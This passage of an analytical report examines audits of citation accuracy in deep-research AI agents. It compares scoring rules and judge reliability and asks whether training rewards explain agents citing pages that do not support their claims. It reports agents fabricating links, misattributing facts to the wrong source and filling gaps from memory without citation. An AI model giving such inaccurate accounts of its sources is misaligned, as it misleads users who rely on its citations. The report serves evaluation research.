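In an example from Venkit and colleagues, an answer makes seven citations, and the cited page supports the statement in four of them, so accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. There are ten cases in which a source supports a statement, and the answer cites the source in four of them, so thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

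They sent 303 questions to the public websites of several search engines and agents. About half were debate questions, many of them phrased towards one side, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. The rest came from experts in various fields. These are the percentages for the agents, along with GPT-5's ordinary web search:

| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Relevant statements without support in any source |
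|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| You.com Deep Research | 72.3 | 83.5 | 74.6 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1 | 13.2 | 90.2 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0 | 9.1 | 97.5 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3 | 27.1 | 53.6 |
| You.com ARI | 39.3 | 96.8 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4 | 17.9 | 58.9 |

The paper's summary gives a range of 40–80% for citation accuracy, but GPT-5's web search is below that range at 31.4%. The text also gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, while the table has 50.3%.

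You.com's ARI agent did well on only one of the two citation measures. It listed almost 200 sources per report and cited nearly every source that could support a statement, but it also cited so many others that only 39% of its citations supported the statements they were attached to.

The last column is harder to trust. Perplexity's agent averaged 30 statements and about six citations per report. If 58% of those citations are accurate, each report has three or four accurate ones on average. But the judge classed only about seven statements per report as relevant and found support for 2.5% of them, or roughly one statement in every six reports. Both results can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations belong to statements the judge classed as irrelevant, or if the two averages weight the reports differently.

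For GPT-5 Deep Research, You.com ARI and GPT-5 with web search, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported ones add up to exactly 100%. The unsupported share is a fraction of the relevant statements only, so the definitions don't explain this, and one column may contain a calculation error. Citation accuracy isn't affected because it is calculated with a separate formula.

### One report, four scores

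The audits use different counting rules, and these can change a score more than a better agent would. Suppose an agent writes six sentences about shift work and adds four links:

| Sentence | Link | What the linked page contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Night-shift nurses at an Oslo hospital sleep 80 minutes less per day. | none | |
| 2. They also leave their jobs sooner. | none | |
| 3. The hospital tried later start times in 2023. | A | Confirms sentence 3, but says nothing about sentences 1 and 2 |
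| 4. Short naps cut errors by a third and halve tiredness. | B | Confirms the figure for errors, but not the one for tiredness |
| 5. One European nurse in five works nights. | C | The page doesn't open |
| 6. Night work raises the risk of diabetes. | D | Confirms the sentence |

The most lenient rule counts links, leaves out the ones that don't open, and accepts partial support. Each row of the next table adds one change to the rule in the row above.

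| Rule | Supported | Counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count links, leave out dead ones, accept partial support | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Count a dead link as a failure | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| Require full support | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Make link A answer for sentences 1 and 2 as well | 2 | 6 | 33% |

The same report scores 100% under one set of rules and 33% under another, with no errors by the judge.

The audits fall at different points between these extremes. Venkit and colleagues leave out pages that their software can't read, about 15% of all addresses, while Li, Zeng and colleagues count the ResearchGate link as a failure. This choice can change a score considerably. If 15% of the citations by GPT-5 Deep Research led to unreadable pages and the audit counted them as failures, its accuracy would fall from 79% to 67%. Some of those pages are real articles behind a paywall, so counting them all as failures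 would be too harsh.

The last row follows Onweller and colleagues' rule, which treats a link as a citation for the sentences before it. They use this rule because models often put a single reference after several related claims. Readers probably interpret such a link the same way, but an agent may have meant it to support only the last sentence. DeepResearch Bench leaves the decision to a judge, which lists the statements that belong to each link. ReportBench's judge looks for statements that contain a link, so it would usually leave out sentences 1 and 2.

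None of these audits scores partial support separately, so the judge must mark sentence 4 as supported or unsupported. Onweller and colleagues tell their judge to fail a claim when one of its facts is missing from the page, so sentence 4 would fail. Du and colleagues ask for sufficient evidence, which a judge could interpret either way.

Repetition also affects the score, because reports often restate their main findings in a conclusion. If the agent repeats sentence 6 at the end with the same link, DeepResearch Bench still counts one pair. An audit that scores every sentence counts a second success, so under the strictest rule the score rises from 33% to 43%, although the report has no new evidence.

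The questions also differ. A survey of published research has clear sources to cite, but an answer to a debate question mixes facts with arguments that a judge may not find on any page.

### How well do the judges agree with people?

Of the five audits, DeepTRACE provides the clearest comparison between a judge and people on whether a source supports a statement. Two people checked 100 pairs of statements and sources, and their answers had a correlation of 0.62 with those of the judge, GPT-5, which Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. If GPT-5 and the people each accepted half of the pairs, that correlation would mean they disagreed on 19 of the 100.

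Errors of that size would make agents look more alike than they are. Suppose the judge gets 19% of supported citations wrong and 19% of unsupported ones. An agent with a true accuracy of 80% would then score about 69%, and one with a true accuracy of 20% would score about 31%, so a 60-point difference would shrink to about 37. Venkit and colleagues, who had the judge make about 80,000 of these checks, call their results descriptive for this reason.

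The evidence for the other audits is thinner:

- Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with it.
- Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 people to score reports on 50 of their tasks. The comparison in the main text concerns the benchmark's report-quality score and doesn't test the citation score.
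- OPPO's team found high agreement between experts and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an average of 0.82 or more on a scale where 1 is perfect. That result is for sorting failures into types and for the checklist, so it doesn't show whether the citation scores are right.
- Li, Zeng and colleagues inspected individual cases and kept every intermediate step so that others could check them.

A judge might also favour models from its own company. GPT-5 ranked OpenAI's agent first in DeepTRACE, and GPT-4o did the same in ReportBench. But GPT-5 also gave its own web search the lowest score in DeepTRACE's agent table, and GPT-4o gave OpenAI's o3 the lowest score in ReportBench's table, which simple favouritism would not produce.

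### Which systems the figures apply to

These figures apply to the systems as they were when the audits ran. Companies update their agents without notice, and Venkit and colleagues publish the date of their test, 27 August 2025, because the same websites may give different answers later. The newest models in the five audits are from the generation of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the audits covers a system released in the second half of 2026.

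*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) was published in October 2026 but tested older systems, two open research frameworks with one running GPT-5 and the other Step-3.5-Flash. The two systems scored 0.468 and 0.414 on DeepResearch Bench's citation framework. These scores are probably citation accuracy, because the paper reports one number for each system instead of separate figures for accuracy and supported citations.

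Yu and colleagues also had GPT-5 read the full record of each rollout and look for content in the report that the retrieved sources didn't support. It found unsupported content in 25 of 100 reports from the framework with GPT-5 and in 80 of 100 from the one with Step-3.5-Flash, though their citation scores differ by only about five points. A citation score can miss much of this content because an agent can fill a gap from memory and leave the sentence without a link.

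Later models do not necessarily cite better. In the comparison by Onweller and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2% for facts, compared with 76.8% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, compared with 58.8% for GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet's score rose from 51.8% for version 4.5 to 58.7% for version 4.6. With about 30 questions per model, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the 23-point drop for Opus is less likely to be.

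## What can the audits tell us about the rewards used in training?

Audits find faults in finished reports, and each kind of fault would lower some reward terms and leave others unchanged. Matching faults to the terms they would lower is fairly reliable, but inferring the training reward from the faults is much less so.

### Which reward terms would detect which failures

| Failure | What would detect it | What would miss it |
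|---|---|---|
| An address or identifier that no tool returned | A lookup against the retrieved passages | A bonus for including a citation tag, or a judge that reads only the report |
| A real page on the right subject that lacks the claimed fact | A support check | The lookup and a relevance check |
| A fact from one retrieved page with a citation to another | A support check on each claim | The lookup, and a support check that pools all the cited pages if the right page is among them |
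| The wrong author in the sentence | A comparison with the source's bibliographic details | The lookup, a relevance check and often a lenient support check |
| A claim that needs a source and has none | A check on uncited claims | Any term that scores only citations |
| An error that came from a faulty summary of a page | A support check against the original page | A support check against the summary |

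The lookup can also be a rule that the agent has to follow. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the paper that belongs to a passage with a missing citation. The model has to answer with a paper that it retrieved and that can be found in Semantic Scholar, a database of scholarly work, so it can't invent one. But the reward treats the original author's choice of source as correct, even if that author cited carelessly.

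The citation reward in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) shows the difference between relevance and support. An LLM judge checks how many facts on a reference list the cited passages cover, and penalizes redundant or irrelevant citations. Suppose an agent writes that the nurses' sleep gap is "two hours" but cites the Oslo hospital's page, which gives it as 80 minutes. The citation reward could still give full marks, because the passage is relevant and covers the needed fact. DR Tulu's judge compares the sentence with the passage, so it should give a lower score.

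A support check can also miss a wrong author, such as the Kulkarni whom OpenAI's agent credited with someone else's paper. DeepRubric's judge receives the cited snippets but no separate list of authors, and a snippet from the middle of a paper probably wouldn't name the paper's authors. *ReCite* (2026) describes an agent that compares each candidate's bibliographic details with the purpose of the citation and searches again if they don't match. A reward could use a simpler check that compares the name in the sentence with the author list in a database.

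### The argument from audits to rewards

In the audit by Onweller and colleagues, the commercial models scored high on whether links worked and pages were relevant, but much lower on whether the pages supported the claims. One would expect this if developers had rewarded models for citing pages on the right subject and never checked the claims against them. Reinforcement learning would then do little to train the models to get the details right.

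Some published training results fit this explanation. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, sourcing got worse under outcome-only training. O-Researcher, which was trained without a citation term in its reward, cited far less accurately than DR Tulu, though on a different benchmark.

But almost any agent would show the same order of scores, because a page has to open before a judge can find it relevant, and it can hardly support a claim without being about the same subject. We could learn about the reward only from the size of the gaps between the scores.

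The high scores for links and relevance also have a simpler explanation. Search engines return working pages that match a query, so an agent that copies addresses from the results will do well on both tests. Onweller and colleagues also gave every model a system prompt that required citations in a set format, which explains why the links were there without any need for a citation reward.

The low support scores could partly come from the audit itself. The relevance judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't mention this limit for the support test, but if it applied there too, a claim supported only further down the page would be marked unsupported.

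High support scores are no easier to interpret, because a system's design can produce them without any citation reward in the model's training. Ai2 ScholarQA's scores may be an example.

### One model under several conditions

The best way to separate training from other causes is to change an agent's tools or search limit while keeping the same model. Shao and colleagues did this with GPT-5, whose citation precision was 25 points lower with DR Tulu's tools than with its own search. Its HealthBench score also fell, from 59.5 to 31.1, although its report quality on DeepResearch Bench barely changed. The citation scores aren't perfectly comparable, because the judge read a different kind of text in each case.

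The search limit can matter as much as the choice of model. From the lowest limit to the highest, GPT-5.4's support score fell by more than the 52-point gap between the best and worst of the 14 models in the main comparison. Without the less reliable score at 2 calls, the drop was still 29 points.

The rates of fabricated links also suggest that the setup matters. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) classifies 4.8% of links from Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search as fabricated, compared with 13.3% from Google's deep-research agent based on the same model. At OpenAI, the deep-research agent had the lower rate, at 3.5% compared with 5.4–8.8% for four models with ordinary search.

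Rao and colleagues suspect that Google's agent blends patterns from several retrieved addresses into new ones, while OpenAI's may cite only pages it has visited. They say they can't verify this without seeing inside the products. The companies may also have trained the agents further, so these comparisons don't necessarily hold the model constant.

Onweller and colleagues ran all 14 models in the same agent with the same instructions, and the support scores still differed widely. The differences probably come largely from the models, but the models differ in size, training text and examples as well as in rewards. They also did different amounts of searching, with the commercial models making between 73 and 211 tool calls.

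### Searches longer than the training

A citation reward can only score the kinds of rollout that occur in training. DR Tulu is limited to 10 tool calls per rollout, and ATTRICITE's model to five actions. An agent trained under limits like these would have no practice at keeping track of 150 tool results, so its citation support could drop sharply in a long search even if its reward had checked every claim.

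This may explain part of GPT-5.4's decline, but OpenAI hasn't published the limits it used in training. Some agents train on longer searches, such as the C-GRPO agent described earlier, which took 41 rounds on one of its training questions. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came by the tenth call, which is within even DR Tulu's limit. If that early drop is real, inexperience with long searches doesn't explain it well.

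DR Tulu shows another way in which training and use can differ. During training, the software cuts long pages short before the agent reads them. When the finished agent runs, Qwen3-8B summarizes them instead. If a summary turns "80 minutes" into "80% less sleep", the agent can repeat the error and cite the page in the correct format. The training reward couldn't penalize this because the agent didn't read summaries during training.

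### What the agents' working records add

Most audits look only at the finished report. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also reconstructs the steps that six agents displayed on their websites while working. When the cited pages didn't support a claim, the researchers checked everything else the agent had retrieved. They call a claim misattributed if another retrieved page supports it, and fabricated if none does, so a fabricated claim can still have a citation to a real page.

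| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Misattributed share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 34% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 45% |
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 50% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 56% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 67% |

The first two columns give shares of all claims, including those the agents made along the way. Zhan and colleagues chose tasks that two other agents had struggled with and added 25 questions with no answer, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

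In a third to two-thirds of the failures, the agent had found the evidence but cited the wrong page. A rubric that scores only the facts would reward these claims because they are right, while a check that each cited page supports its claim would penalize them. The result fits the idea that developers reward facts more than sources, but an agent could also make this mistake by mixing up pages in a long context.

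The timing of the errors doesn't settle the question. Zhan and colleagues traced errors back to the earlier errors they built on. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of these original errors came in the first third of the search, before the context was at its longest. But an early error has more steps left to spread, so early errors would dominate this count even if agents made mistakes at a steady rate. Other measurements fit overload better. The agents used fewer of the retrieved passages as the search went on, even when the later passages were more relevant.

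Several other causes would also leave links and relevance high while lowering support:

- **Lost connections.** *IterSynth* (2026) describes an agent whose running summary sometimes recorded two facts but left out the relation between them. An agent with notes like these might remember the 80 minutes and the World Health Organization, but not that the figure came from Oslo.
- **Blocked pages.** Between 6.6% and 17% of the ExpertQA links refused the link checker that Rao and colleagues used, mostly at academic publishers. An agent that meets the same block may have only a search snippet to work from. Yu and colleagues list reliance on snippets as a separate type of error.
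- **Gaps filled from memory.** Yu and colleagues observe that agents often do this when the request demands a complex structure and the evidence is incomplete.
- **Links added after writing.** Software may look for a page that seems to match a finished sentence. This probably doesn't affect the audit by Onweller and colleagues, whose agent asked the models to write their own citations, but it could affect commercial products.

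The audit teams mostly blame causes of this kind. Onweller and colleagues blame information overload, and Rao and colleagues blame retrieval. Zhan and colleagues recommend correcting errors earlier in the search, but say their method shows only where errors arise in the process, not what causes them inside the model.

### Rewards or imitation

Naboulsi comes closer to testing the effect of training, by comparing open models at successive stages of their development. Across 12 models, none with search tools, the odds that an answer contained a fabricated citation were about 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning as in the base model. They were about 17 times as high after the next stage, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better, and remained at about that level after the last stage.

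Most of the increase therefore appeared before any training stage that used preferences or rewards. If the same is true of search agents, an audit could find a fault that the agent learned from its examples and the reward merely failed to remove. Good habits can also come from examples, as DeepRubric's apparently did.

Contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, fabrication did not rise most on questions about real but obscure works, where the incentive to invent a source should be strongest. He concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could prove that the reward causes fabrication. His judge also never returned the verdict "real work, wrong claim", so the study provides no evidence about unsupported citations.

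### An experiment that changes only the reward

Two published comparisons come close to this experiment. Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu with and without its citation reward, but both versions had already trained with the reward for 650 steps. *MCite-RL* (2026) compares similar models trained with and without a citation reward on questions that require evidence from images as well as text. Citation precision rose slightly and then levelled off without the reward, but improved further with it, including on unfamiliar kinds of material. However, the developers made these measurements themselves, and finding visual evidence is a different task from writing a long report from live web pages.

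A better experiment would start with one base model, fine-tune it on one set of examples, and make three copies. All three would train on the same questions and rubrics, with these differences:

| Copy | Citation reward |
|---|---|
| No citation term | None |
| Presence and relevance | Pays for valid identifiers and pages on the right subject |
| Support | Also checks whether the cited passages back each claim |

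The middle copy is trained with the reward that, according to the argument from audits, commercial developers use. Each version would need at least three training runs so that the auditors could tell the effect of the reward from ordinary variation between runs.

A team that had no part in the training would then audit the reports without knowing which copy wrote them. The team's judge should come from a different model family than the training judge, and people should check a sample of its decisions. The auditors would fetch the live pages, but they would also need the text that each agent saw. Otherwise they couldn't tell an agent's mistake from a page that had changed or a summary that was wrong.

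The judge should score the three sets of reports in mixed order, because its scoring may drift over time. Partway through Naboulsi's study, the share of citations his judge classed as fabricated rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. If auditors scored one copy's reports before such a shift and another's after it, they could find a 12-point difference that had nothing to do with the agents.

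The auditors should also count the supported claims in each report, in case a copy has learned to delete difficult facts or make them vague. Finally, they should test each copy at several search limits, such as 10, 50 and 150 tool calls.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| All three copies have high relevance and equally low support | The pattern in the audits says little about the reward |
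| Only the support copy has high support | A missing support check can produce the pattern |
| The support copy leads at 10 calls but not at 150 | The check helps only under conditions close to those in training |

The second result would make a missing support check a more plausible explanation for agents that show the same pattern under the same conditions. It still would not prove that a particular company left out the check, since the other causes could also be affecting its product.

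The nine runs would take a lot of compute, but a well-funded group could do them. DR Tulu's 4,000 training steps took about 27,000 GPU hours, and its citation precision had already passed 90% by step 1,000. At the same rate, nine runs of 1,000 steps would take about 61,000 GPU hours, a little over twice as many as the original run.
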